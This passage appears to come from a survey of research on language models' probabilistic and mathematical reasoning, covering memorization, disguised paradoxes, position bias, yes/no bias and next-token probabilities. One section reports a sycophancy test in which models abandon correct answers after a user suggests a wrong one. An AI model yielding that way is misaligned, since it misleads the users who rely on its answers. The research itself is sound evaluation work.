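| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The large fall in the last column can't be attributed to memorization alone, because the hard versions were meant to require more advanced mathematics. A solver with no memory of the originals would do worse on them too. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 errors on hard versions whose easier forms the model had solved. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that most of the errors had other causes.

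The simple variants give a clearer sign of contamination. MATH has a training set and a test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test set it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants, so its apparent skill on the training problems was almost entirely memorization. GPT-4o shows a weaker form of the same pattern, losing 8 points on the training problems and 1 point on the test problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost slightly more on the test set, though that set is also public.

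Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all models with the simple variants. On the hard variants, the example gave the stronger models some useful mathematics but also misled them into copying the old solution, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### Changes that make a problem easier

Making a problem easier avoids the difficulty with hard variants, because a solver who reads carefully should then do better. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 famous puzzles until they were trivial. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all be the same colour, because that would require two of the counts to be zero. Each meeting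 lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, which shifts all three remainders after division by 3 by the same amount. The remainders start out different, so they stay different, and no two counts can both be zero.

The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons, and the answer is now an easy yes because the purple and yellow ones pair off and all turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the edited ones, often because they reused steps from the famous solution.

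Malek and colleagues tested whether the models failed the easy puzzles because they couldn't do the logic. They retold 64 of these puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever two rivals meet, both convert to the third team. Every model did better on the retold puzzles than on the same puzzles in the famous wording. So the models could do at least some of the reasoning they had failed to do, and the familiar wording had interfered. Most studies of the subject lack this valuable control.

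### Token bias and McNemar's test

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study of language models' probability judgements. It defines a model as having token bias if changing words that don't affect the logic of a task shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

Much of the study concerns the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? People tend to choose the second description. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be the more probable one. In general,

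$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

A model might have learned this rule, or only that texts about Linda end with a particular answer. Jiang and colleagues generated 500 new problems of the same kind and posed each one twice, once after a solved example of the Linda problem and once after a solved example of a similar problem about a man called Bob.

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare such pairs. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in a familiar and a disguised form, with these results:

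| | Disguised form solved | Disguised form failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar form solved** | 60 | 18 |
| **Familiar form failed** | 4 | 18 |

The model solves 78% of the familiar forms and 64% of the disguised ones. In 78 pairs the result was the same both times, and these carry no information about which form is easier. That leaves 22 pairs. If the wording made no difference, each of them would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test measures how far the split of 18 to 4 is from even:

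$$\frac{(18-4)^2}{18+4} = \frac{196}{22} \approx 8.9$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 8.9 or more about 0.3% of the time. With few pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly, which is about 0.4% for a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 in either direction. A handful of pairs can prove little, because even if only five pairs differ and all five favour the familiar form, the probability is still about 6%.

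GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 of the 500 problems only after the Linda example and 13 only after the Bob example, which gives a statistic of about 76. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly, where the corresponding counts were 14 and 18. When the prompt asked it to reason step by step, they were 64 and 22.

The test can establish that a difference is not due to chance, but it can't identify the cause. Jiang and colleagues attribute this difference to the name "Linda", but their Bob example also has a different biography and lists the two options in the opposite order, so the correct choice moves from first place to second. A model that copied the position of the correct answer in the example would produce the same kind of result even if the name had no effect.

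Some of Jiang and colleagues' other comparisons don't involve familiar problems. When they replaced the tempting detail in the longer option with an irrelevant one, GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 problems only in the new form and 5 only in the original. This is a serious weakness and counts as token bias by their definition, but it arises because a plausible story misleads the model, as it also misleads people. Three worked examples almost eliminated the weakness, leaving only one problem in 400 with different results in its two forms. In another comparison, they replaced celebrities with unknown people, so that a question about Taylor Swift's next tour became one about Lauren's. Every model did significantly better without the celebrity under at least one style of prompt, but only 19 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt showed a significant difference.

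### Textbook exercises and counterintuitive problems

The most direct recent evidence on probability problems comes from Avena and colleagues, whose textbook results the previous section mentioned. They tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4, each with and without reasoning mode, for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted 50 exercises from an Italian university textbook and 20 counterintuitive problems, on which a quick intuitive answer tends to be wrong. It attempted every problem four times, and its score is the average.

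The 16 configurations averaged 0.96 on the textbook exercises, and nine of them exceeded 0.99. On the counterintuitive problems they averaged 0.59, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 in reasoning mode, scored 0.84. Reasoning mode made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a much larger one on the counterintuitive problems, with Mistral Large 3 as the one clear exception.

The figures of 0.96 and 0.59 come from different problems, which differ in more than familiarity. Some of the 20 are short, such as one about a blindfolded man who can tell red apples from green ones by touch with 85% accuracy. He draws an apple from a basket of 54 red and 6 green ones and calls it green. The chance that he is right is 17/44, or about 39%, by the same calculation as in the mammogram problem. Others are long, such as one in which a host hides 100 coin tosses under numbered cups. Alice checks the cups in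 order while Bob checks the odd numbers first, and whoever first sees two heads wins. In the companion collection, Avena and colleagues find that the ratio of their chances of winning is about 0.75 by splitting the game into four kinds of ending and adding up dozens of terms for each player. A model could make a mistake in that calculation without being misled by intuition. The set also includes the greenhouse and bus problems, whose answer keys are open to dispute.

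### The same paradox in two forms

A second experiment in the same study is better evidence because it compares well-known paradoxes with disguised versions of them. In the disguised Linda problem, Alice has four well-behaved dogs, and the model has to decide whether one of them, Hercules, is more likely to be bad or to be both bad and well groomed. Another disguise replaces a puzzle about absent-minded airline passengers with one about dogs choosing kennels.

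Another item is based on a puzzle about a family that has children until the boys outnumber the girls. In the new version, a couple on a 20-day holiday go to the sea each day until they have seen more calm days than rough ones, or until the holiday ends. Calm and rough days are equally likely, and the task is to find the ratio between the average numbers of each that they see. The ratio is 1, although many readers will expect more calm days because the couple stop as soon as calm days are ahead. Each day they go is equally likely to add a calm or a rough day, whatever has happened before, so the two averages are the same.

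The models solved nearly all the classic versions, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their average accuracy fell by more than 20% on the disguised versions. Avena and colleagues had also found that current models no longer make the errors that earlier studies reported on classic tests of cognitive bias. Avena and colleagues think the models succeed on the classic forms partly because they recognize them.

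### The Monty Hall problem with a golden sheep

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two, never the one with the car. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice is wrong two-thirds of the time, and whenever it is wrong, the car is behind the remaining door.

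In Avena and colleagues' version, the three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a "golden sheep" whose billionaire owner will pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant wants the golden sheep and can recognize it, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one. The contestant must then decide whether it is better to switch.

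Imagine 600 games, with each prize behind the chosen door in 200 of them.

| Behind the chosen door | Games | What the host can open | Games in which we see the ordinary sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 200 | only the ordinary sheep | 200 |
| Ordinary sheep | 200 | only the golden sheep | 0 |
| Car | 200 | either sheep, with equal chance | 100 |

We see the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and in 200 of them the golden sheep is behind the chosen door. In the form of Bayes' rule,

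$$P(\text{golden sheep behind our door} \mid \text{ordinary sheep shown}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

So the contestant, who doesn't want the car, should stay. Switching would still win the car two times out of three, because in those same 200 games the car is behind the other closed door.

Several models answered "switch" to the golden sheep problem. They had evidently recognized the Monty Hall problem and given its usual answer, which is wrong here. A model that fails on the seaside problem may instead have missed its connection with the family, and so not used a method that would have worked. The golden sheep problem is a change of structure in MATH-Perturb's sense, since it reverses the answer. An average over both kinds of item doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from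 each.

### How much weight the paired result can bear

Matching each paradox with its disguised version removes much of the difference in difficulty, but not all of it, because a new story may be longer or less clear than a classic text that writers have polished for decades. Avena and colleagues left out the two-envelope pair because their version adds a random prize fund and requires calculating an expected value, which takes much more work than the original.

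Without that pair, the 20 problems can supply at most 19 pairs, and probably far fewer, because several of the problems have no famous original. The 16 configurations and four runs give many answers to each problem but don't add problems, so a few badly worded ones could account for much of the average.

The disguises didn't always work, either, since some of the stronger models named the source problem in their answers. A better disguise would have produced a larger fall in accuracy if recognizing the problem helped these models, but a smaller one if it led them to give the classic answer, as with the golden sheep.

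The average also includes the eight configurations without reasoning mode, and the worst results on the disguised problems came from these. The 20% figure is probably too pessimistic for someone using a model in reasoning mode.

Avena and colleagues conclude that language models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", which is a stronger claim than their data allow. Accuracy on the classic versions was close to perfect, so a fall of a little over 20% means the models still solved most of the disguised ones. The result does undermine the use of famous problems as evidence of probabilistic reasoning. A model that solves Monty Hall in its usual wording may well fail on a variant that takes four lines of arithmetic.

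### Misleading hints

The same study tested the models for sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. After each problem, the researchers added a passage beginning "My take", in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They measured the drop in each model's score as a percentage of its earlier score, so a 34% drop would take a model from 0.60 to about 0.40.

| Content of the hint | Average relative loss |
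|---|---|
| A wrong answer of the kind human intuition suggests | 11% |
| The same answer with a faulty argument by the researchers | 7% |
| A wrong answer and argument that a model had produced earlier | 34% |

Every configuration lost accuracy, and reasoning mode did not clearly reduce the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which had done well without hints, were among the most vulnerable to the model-written arguments.

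It seems odd that adding a faulty argument to the wrong answer reduced the damage, but the argument may give the model something to refute. For the hints written by models, the researchers took the wrong answer of the best-scoring model that had failed on each problem. These hints therefore contained the mistakes of strong solvers, which often differ from those that human intuition suggests. The 34% may reflect better arguments, more tempting answers or both.

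These losses are harder to explain by familiarity, since the problems were already disguised when the models first solved them. They show that a correct answer can be fragile. Some models gave up an answer they had been able to derive, even though the text supplies everything needed for the calculation and the user's opinion adds no relevant information.

### Evidence from newer models

The models that Avena and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that models released between July and September 2026 solved up to 91 of 100 difficult mathematics questions, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in the lead. Better mathematical ability should help with the long calculations in the counterintuitive set, but it won't necessarily help with the golden sheep problem, where the calculation is easy and the hard part is noticing that it is needed. Nobody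 seems to have repeated the paired comparison of probability problems on these newer models.

The closest thing to a replication is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models of the same generation, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 well-known riddles and an altered version of each. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. The models solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions. All nine did worse on the altered versions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse.

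This study also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. None of the other studies links recall to success and failure on individual items, and this link is much stronger evidence that models rely on memory than a fall in accuracy alone.

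The 100 people in the study showed the reverse pattern, scoring 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. This comparison is less informative because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, whose memory might have misled them as it did the models. All nine models also ran without reasoning mode, the setting in which Avena and colleagues found the weakest results.

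Anyone who wants to repeat the probability experiment will need to disguise the problems in new ways. Avena and colleagues published all 20 counterintuitive problems with their solutions in June 2026, so later models may have been trained on them. Putting new numbers into the old templates wouldn't be enough, because models can also learn a template's patterns, as the results on CLadder showed.

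## How the form of the answer changes the result

Evaluators can give a model the same information but change the form of the answer, asking for a letter from a list, a yes or no, or the next word of a sentence. If the model has worked out how likely something is, its answers should agree across these forms. They often don't, and it takes some care to tell whether the model or the test is at fault.

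### Choosing from a list

Multiple choice is popular because a program can mark it, but a model's choice can depend on the position of the correct option. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this with MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran the whole set four times, with every correct answer at A in the first run, B in the second, and so on. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst runs, in percentage points. A model unaffected by position would have a gap close to zero.

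| Model | Answering at once | Writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Writing out steps helped most models but didn't eliminate the effect of position. GPT-5.2 still had a 20.8-point gap on Chinese questions when it wrote out steps. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's gap to 56.9 points, perhaps because some letters were correct more often than others in those examples.

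The options alone can also reveal the answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the options, without the questions. All 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

Some of this success came from crude cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" from a list of otherwise kitchen-related options, but missed the answer after the researchers changed it to a gas stove. Models also tried to infer the missing question. On the science set, when a model did this and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly. Inferring a hidden question takes knowledge, so Balepur and colleagues reject the usual view that success without the question is always a flaw. Such success still means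 that a multiple-choice score partly measures how well a model uses the options to find the answer.

### Inferences with "probably", "might" and "must"

A model may tend to answer "yes" or tend to answer "no", whatever the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models for this bias, using 14,320 prompts generated from 15 templates. The prompts used inferences that express probability in words. For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, it follows that he might be there, but the reverse doesn't follow.

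The templates cover ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. One invalid pattern, which philosophers call "conjunctivitis", goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both A and B". Suppose Savir and Ashwin each have a 60% chance of coming and decide independently. The chance that both come is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so they probably won't both come even though each is likely to.

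Each question also has a negated form. "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" becomes "Is it false that Savir might be at the party?", and the correct answer changes from Yes to No. This makes it easy to detect a fixed preference for either answer.

### The competence floor

A model that always says Yes gets about half of these questions right, the same as a coin. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate two accuracies, one for questions whose correct answer is Yes and one for questions whose correct answer is No. The competence floor is the lower of the two:

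$$\text{Floor} = \min(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Yes}},\ \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{No}})$$

The two accuracies are averages over valid and invalid inferences, with equal weight for each:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{Yes}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{valid, affirmative} + \text{invalid, negated}) \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{No}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{valid, negated} + \text{invalid, affirmative})$$

A model that always answers Yes is right on every Yes question and wrong on every No question, so its floor is zero. Guessing by coin flip gives a floor of 0.5, and perfect reasoning gives a floor of 1. The table shows six of the 29 models. Overall accuracy isn't the average of the two columns beside it because it weights the questions differently.

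| Model | Overall accuracy | Correct answer Yes | Correct answer No | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 67% | 87% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 74% | 64% | 0.642 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 57% | 82% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 46% | 80% | 0.455 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 61% | 29% | 89% | 0.287 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55% | 94% | 10% | 0.095 |

Qwen3 0.6B answers Yes to almost every question and Granite is heavily biased towards No, but their overall scores of 55% and 61% don't show this. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

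That count depends a good deal on which models were tested. Hasan and colleagues wanted others to be able to repeat their work, so 26 of the 29 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. About half have fewer than ten billion parameters, and none of those beat chance. The researchers also turned reasoning mode off or set it to its lowest level.

### Negated questions and a doubtful answer key

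The stronger models' lowest scores come mainly from negated questions about invalid inferences. Such a question would read, "Savir might be at the party. Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 25% of these correctly, compared with 89% of affirmative questions about valid inferences and 87% of affirmative questions about invalid ones.

The answer key lists Yes as correct. But the premise leaves open whether Savir's attendance is probable, so a careful reader would answer that we can't tell. Marking Yes as correct confuses a conclusion that doesn't follow with one that is false. When the question is worded "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", Yes is correct, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on questions worded with "valid" and "invalid", and between 85% and 88% on questions about what is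 true, correct or probable.

The largest effect came from the word "not". Hasan and colleagues expressed the same negation either in a single word ("incorrect" or "invalid") or with "not" ("not correct" or "not valid"). Gemma 4 12B scored 77.6% with the single words and 13.7% with "not", a gap of 64 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61 points lower with "not".

The model scored 13.7% on yes-or-no questions, which is far below chance, so it was consistently giving the opposite of the keyed answer rather than guessing. In ordinary English, the natural answer to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" is "Yes, he might", but the key requires "No". The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity, which makes the 64-point gap better evidence against asking such questions than evidence about how the model reasons about probability.

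They also recalculated the floor without any negated questions. Ten models then beat chance, and the ranking stayed much the same. Gemma 4 31B scored 98%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87%, and Qwen3 0.6B scored 3%. The weaker models therefore do have a fixed preference for one answer, but the best ones draw most of these inferences correctly when the question isn't negated.

One other result looks worse for the models than it is. When two people were each likely to attend the same event, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the inference that both were likely to attend (an error called conjunctivitis) 96% of the time. Its score fell to 56% when one person was likely to attend an event and likely to give a presentation there. But anyone who presents at an event also attends it, so doing both is exactly as likely as presenting. A model that used this knowledge would answer Yes and be marked wrong.

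### Finishing a sentence instead of answering a question

Researchers can also test how a model handles probabilities without asking it a question. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2026) compares models' multiple-choice answers with the next-token probabilities they give to the outcomes in an unfinished text. An earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024), used older models.

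One prompt describes a fair four-sided die, says that someone casts it, and ends with "The die lands on face number". The evaluator then records the probabilities that the model assigns to 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the next token. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets the same description and picks the probability of face 1 from five fractions. The first method requires full access to next-token probabilities, so all ten models in the 2026 study, from Phi-4 to Qwen3 235B, are open-weight.

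| Scenario | Prompts | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 939 | one to three dice with 4 to 12 faces, sometimes with an earlier roll or a hint about the result |
| Statistics | 200 | a hospital worker and the rates of three conditions in two groups |
| Coins | 162 | two to four coins, fair or biased |
| Preference | 54 | a random choice between two named options, such as Left and Right |
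| Choice | 15 | a random choice among two, four or six letters |

The correct distribution is always easy to compute. Suppose two coins are each five times as likely to land on heads as on tails, so each has a 5/6 probability of heads. The probability of two heads is then 25/36 (69%), of one head 10/36 (28%), and of no heads 1/36 (3%). The evaluator compares these figures with the model's probabilities for "2", "1" and "0" at the end of the sentence.

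Mondal and colleagues found that the models generally did well on the multiple-choice questions, but that their probabilities for the unfinished texts often differed greatly from the correct ones.

### The case of Sam

One published prompt in the statistics scenario concerns a hospital worker called Jean. It gives the share of staff who work on maternity wards, 17%, and the rates of three conditions among those staff and among other staff. It doesn't specify where Jean works, so by the law of total probability, Jean's probability of each condition is a weighted average of the two rates. For anxiety it is 0.17 × 13% + 0.83 × 8%, or about 8.9%.

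| Condition | Maternity wards (17% of staff) | Elsewhere (83% of staff) | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 14% | 13.0% |
| Depression | 2% | 6% | 5.3% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 8% | 8.9% |

Anxiety is the commonest condition on maternity wards, but Jean is more likely to have burnout, because most staff work elsewhere.

Mondal and colleagues discuss at length the case of a worker called Sam, for whom anxiety is about 11% likely and burnout about 15%. The model gave the correct multiple-choice option a probability of 99.96%, but when it had to complete the diagnosis, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%.

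The two tasks differ in more than their form. Jean's multiple-choice question asks only for the probability of anxiety, which a model can get right without calculating the rate of burnout it needs for the diagnosis. A model that writes the wrong diagnosis may therefore not have known the right one, even if it answered the multiple-choice question correctly.

The answer choices also let a model solve the question without any multiplication. The options for Jean are 8%, 9%, 13%, 54% and 57%. The correct answer is a weighted average of 8% and 13%, so it must lie between them, and 9% is the only option that does.

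The instructions also differ. For the multiple-choice question, the model must put its final answer, and nothing else, in square brackets, so it can write out the calculation first. For the diagnosis, the researchers start the model's reply with "I conclude that Jean is most likely to suffer from". The next word has to be the condition, so the model must weigh the rates without any written working.

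The model still finished a sentence about the most likely condition with the wrong one, "anxiety", and gave it a probability of 99%. A doctor who read that sentence in a longer report would have no sign that anything was wrong. The example doesn't show whether the model failed to use something it had worked out or never worked it out. It may have taken the highest figure in the list for maternity wards and ignored how few staff work there.

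### Equal options, earlier rolls and hints

In the simplest scenario, models are asked to choose at random among letters described as equally likely, yet every model favoured A. The table gives the probability of A for the least and most skewed models and the average across all ten models.

| Number of options | Correct | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of ten models | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
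| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

The answer can depend on the option labels as well as their order. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured whichever of "Heads" and "Tails" came first, as expected, but when the options were "Left" and "Right", it did not favour "Right" even when "Right" came first.

Irrelevant earlier events also changed the models' probabilities. After a fair die lands on 1, the next roll is still equally likely to land on any face, but some models' probabilities shifted towards the earlier number and others' away from it. The 2024 version reports the largest error in any face's probability. Across eleven models that had not yet had instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, this error averaged 0.11 for a single die and 0.21 when the text included an earlier roll.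 Earlier events worsened some models' multiple-choice answers as well as their completions of unfinished sentences.

When the prompt included hints about the result, the pattern in the 2024 version was the reverse of Sam's case. For example, if a four-sided die has landed on an even number greater than 2, the result must be 4, and the models gave 4 a probability between 60% and 98% as the next token. On the multiple-choice question, however, ten of the eleven models chose a wrong option at least 95% of the time. So many models may have failed such an easy problem because of the wording or the options. Next-token probabilities better reflected what the models had taken from the text here.

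The 2026 version nevertheless lists hints among the things that distort the models' probabilities. Both findings can be true, because in the earlier data the models had largely ruled out the impossible faces but often divided the probability unevenly among the possible ones.

### Whether next-token probabilities are beliefs

All of these comparisons assume that a model's probability for the word "anxiety" should match the probability that Sam has anxiety. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that there is usually no reason to expect this. They distinguish three things that a probability over words might describe: how people tend to continue a text, which reply is best, and how likely an event is.

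Imagine a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time. A model that imitates ordinary text will reproduce people's habits of writing about coins, which may favour heads for reasons that have nothing to do with this coin. A model that has to predict the next toss is in a different position. If it says "heads" with probability *r* and the coin lands on heads with probability *p*, its chance of being right is

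$$r\,p + (1-r)(1-p) = (1-p) + r\,(2p-1)$$

Suppose a model must predict a coin flip by answering "heads" or "tails", and the coin lands on heads with probability *p*. If the model says "heads" with probability *r*, its expected accuracy is *rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is above one half, this rises with *r*, so the best policy is to say "heads" every time. With *p* = 0.7, always saying "heads" is right 70% of the time, while saying it 70% of the time is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A model that gives "heads" a next-token probability of 100% is therefore predicting as well as it can, and it may still correctly estimate a 30% chance of tails.

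A language model first learns to match the frequencies in a huge body of text. Developers then train it to give good replies by rewarding individual replies, and the highest reward comes from always giving the best one. This pushes the model to concentrate probability on that reply, so it will look overconfident if researchers interpret the resulting probabilities as degrees of belief. Wagner and Abend call this interpretation "a category error". They recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, because the accurate reply to that request is the probability itself. They accept that models' stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but they think better models can correct this.

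*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o complete a sentence about the colour of a marble drawn from a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct probability is about 50%. On 165,000 problems of this sort, a rule that always gave the more common colour 70% came closer to the true probabilities than any of the 12 models tested.

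If the model's job is to name the likelier colour, giving red a probability of 99.7% is nearly perfect. Lovering and colleagues also found that instruction tuning greatly narrowed the spread of the models' probabilities, as we would expect from Wagner and Abend's account. But the prompts told the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text, so the researchers had not asked them to name the likelier colour.

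*Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes asking the model whether a claim is true and taking the total probability of all the ways of saying yes as its degree of belief. The choice of wording then matters less, since "yes" and "that's right" both count. But the argument about prediction still applies. Sam probably doesn't have anxiety, so the best answer to "Does Sam have anxiety?" is "no", and a good predictor would say so nearly every time. The method would then record a belief close to 0% instead of 11%. The result would also reflect any fixed preference for Yes or No, such as those of the weaker models in Hasan and colleagues' tests.

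*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes three quantities: the probability a model assigns to a phrase as a continuation, the number it writes when asked for a probability, and the correct posterior. Any agreement between them therefore has to be tested.

### What survives the objection

Mondal and colleagues reply that a model that settles on one outcome should at least pick the most likely one, and that the models often don't. This is a good reply when one outcome is more likely than the rest.

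The sentence about Sam asks for the condition that Sam is most likely to have, so putting 99% on one word is reasonable, but that word should be "burnout". Lovering and colleagues found that when the text named purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o-mini favoured purple in all 100 versions of the problem. This included versions in which white was more common, where favouring purple is wrong under any account of good prediction.

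The reply doesn't work when the options are equally likely. Any of six equally likely letters is as good a prediction as another, so a model that always says A loses no accuracy. The same is true of a single fair die, with or without an earlier roll. These results are therefore poor evidence that the models hold false beliefs. They still matter because anyone who uses a model to simulate random events will get badly skewed data, and a bias toward the first letter could also affect scores on multiple-choice tests.

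For sums of dice or biased coins, average errors aren't enough to settle the question. The most likely total of two four-sided dice is 5, with a probability of 25%. A model that puts 100% on 5 makes the best possible prediction of the total, but its largest error is 0.75. If a model instead spreads its probability evenly over the seven possible totals, its largest error is only 0.11, even though it hasn't identified the most likely one. To answer Wagner and Abend, an evaluator would have to report how often the outcome a model ranks highest is actually the most likely.

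A result that a hint has ruled out should get a probability of zero, whether we read the numbers as beliefs or as predictions. Judging by the 2024 version, the models did fairly well at this.

The objection also applies to evidence in the models' favour. If a high next-token probability may reflect only a strong preference for one reply, the 99.96% on Sam's multiple-choice question doesn't show that the model was confident in its calculation.

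### What reasoning mode changes

A model in reasoning mode can calculate before it answers, which removes some of the effects of form. Li and colleagues describe such models as "nearly immune" to the position of the correct answer, though for MMLU they tested only two DeepSeek models in this mode. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), by contrast, reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct answer usually moved reasoning models' scores by more than 5 points. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference, since a model that can't work out the answer has to choose on some other basis.

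In Balepur and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and question set when the models saw the whole question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Longer reasoning also added little to GPT-5 Mini's success with the options alone. Reasoning therefore seems to help models solve the questions more than it helps them exploit the format.

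In a related task, people and models gather evidence and then draw a conclusion from it. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* finds that extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions but did much less for the choice of evidence. Reasoning might well improve the results on "probably" and "might" too, but Hasan and colleagues' figures don't show whether it would, because they describe answers given at once. Reasoning also wouldn't correct an answer key that treats an open question as a false statement.

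Mondal and colleagues write all the text up to the word whose probability they measure, so the models have no chance to reason before answering. Two of the ten models had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, but this training didn't help them under these conditions. One of them, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, gave A a probability of 0.84 when there were two equal options, compared with 0.72 for the original Llama.

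A model that reasons first tends to copy its result into the answer, so an evaluator would have to use repeated runs instead of next-token probabilities. For Sam, the evaluator would let the model reason, ask it to finish the same sentence, and record how often it writes "burnout". If it nearly always did, the original error would come from having to choose a word without reasoning first, and the apparent conflict between the model's knowledge and its answer would largely disappear.

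The error would still matter in use, because models often make claims about what is likely in the middle of a paragraph, with no calculation beforehand. Mondal and colleagues argue that people most commonly use models this way. A multiple-choice test does not detect mistakes in such text.

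## Whether a model's probabilities agree with one another

Suppose a doctor asks a model how likely a patient is to have cancer, and the model answers 70%. In a new conversation, with the same notes, the doctor asks how likely the patient is not to have cancer, and the model answers 60%. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%, so the doctor can tell that something is wrong without waiting for a biopsy.

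A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The 70% and 60% above fail this test, as does the common mistake in the Linda problem. An evaluator can look for such conflicts without an answer key, so the check also works on questions whose answers nobody can compute, such as those about a patient's notes.

### How coherence differs from calibration and accuracy

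A model can be perfectly calibrated and still contradict itself. Suppose a model assesses 100 high-risk patients, of whom 80 are ill, and 100 low-risk patients, of whom 20 are ill. Asked whether a patient is ill, it answers 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. Asked whether a patient is healthy, it answers 50% for everyone. Half of all the patients are healthy, so each figure matches how often the event occurs among the patients given that figure. But the model has given each high-risk patient an 80% chance of being ill and a 50% chance of being healthy.

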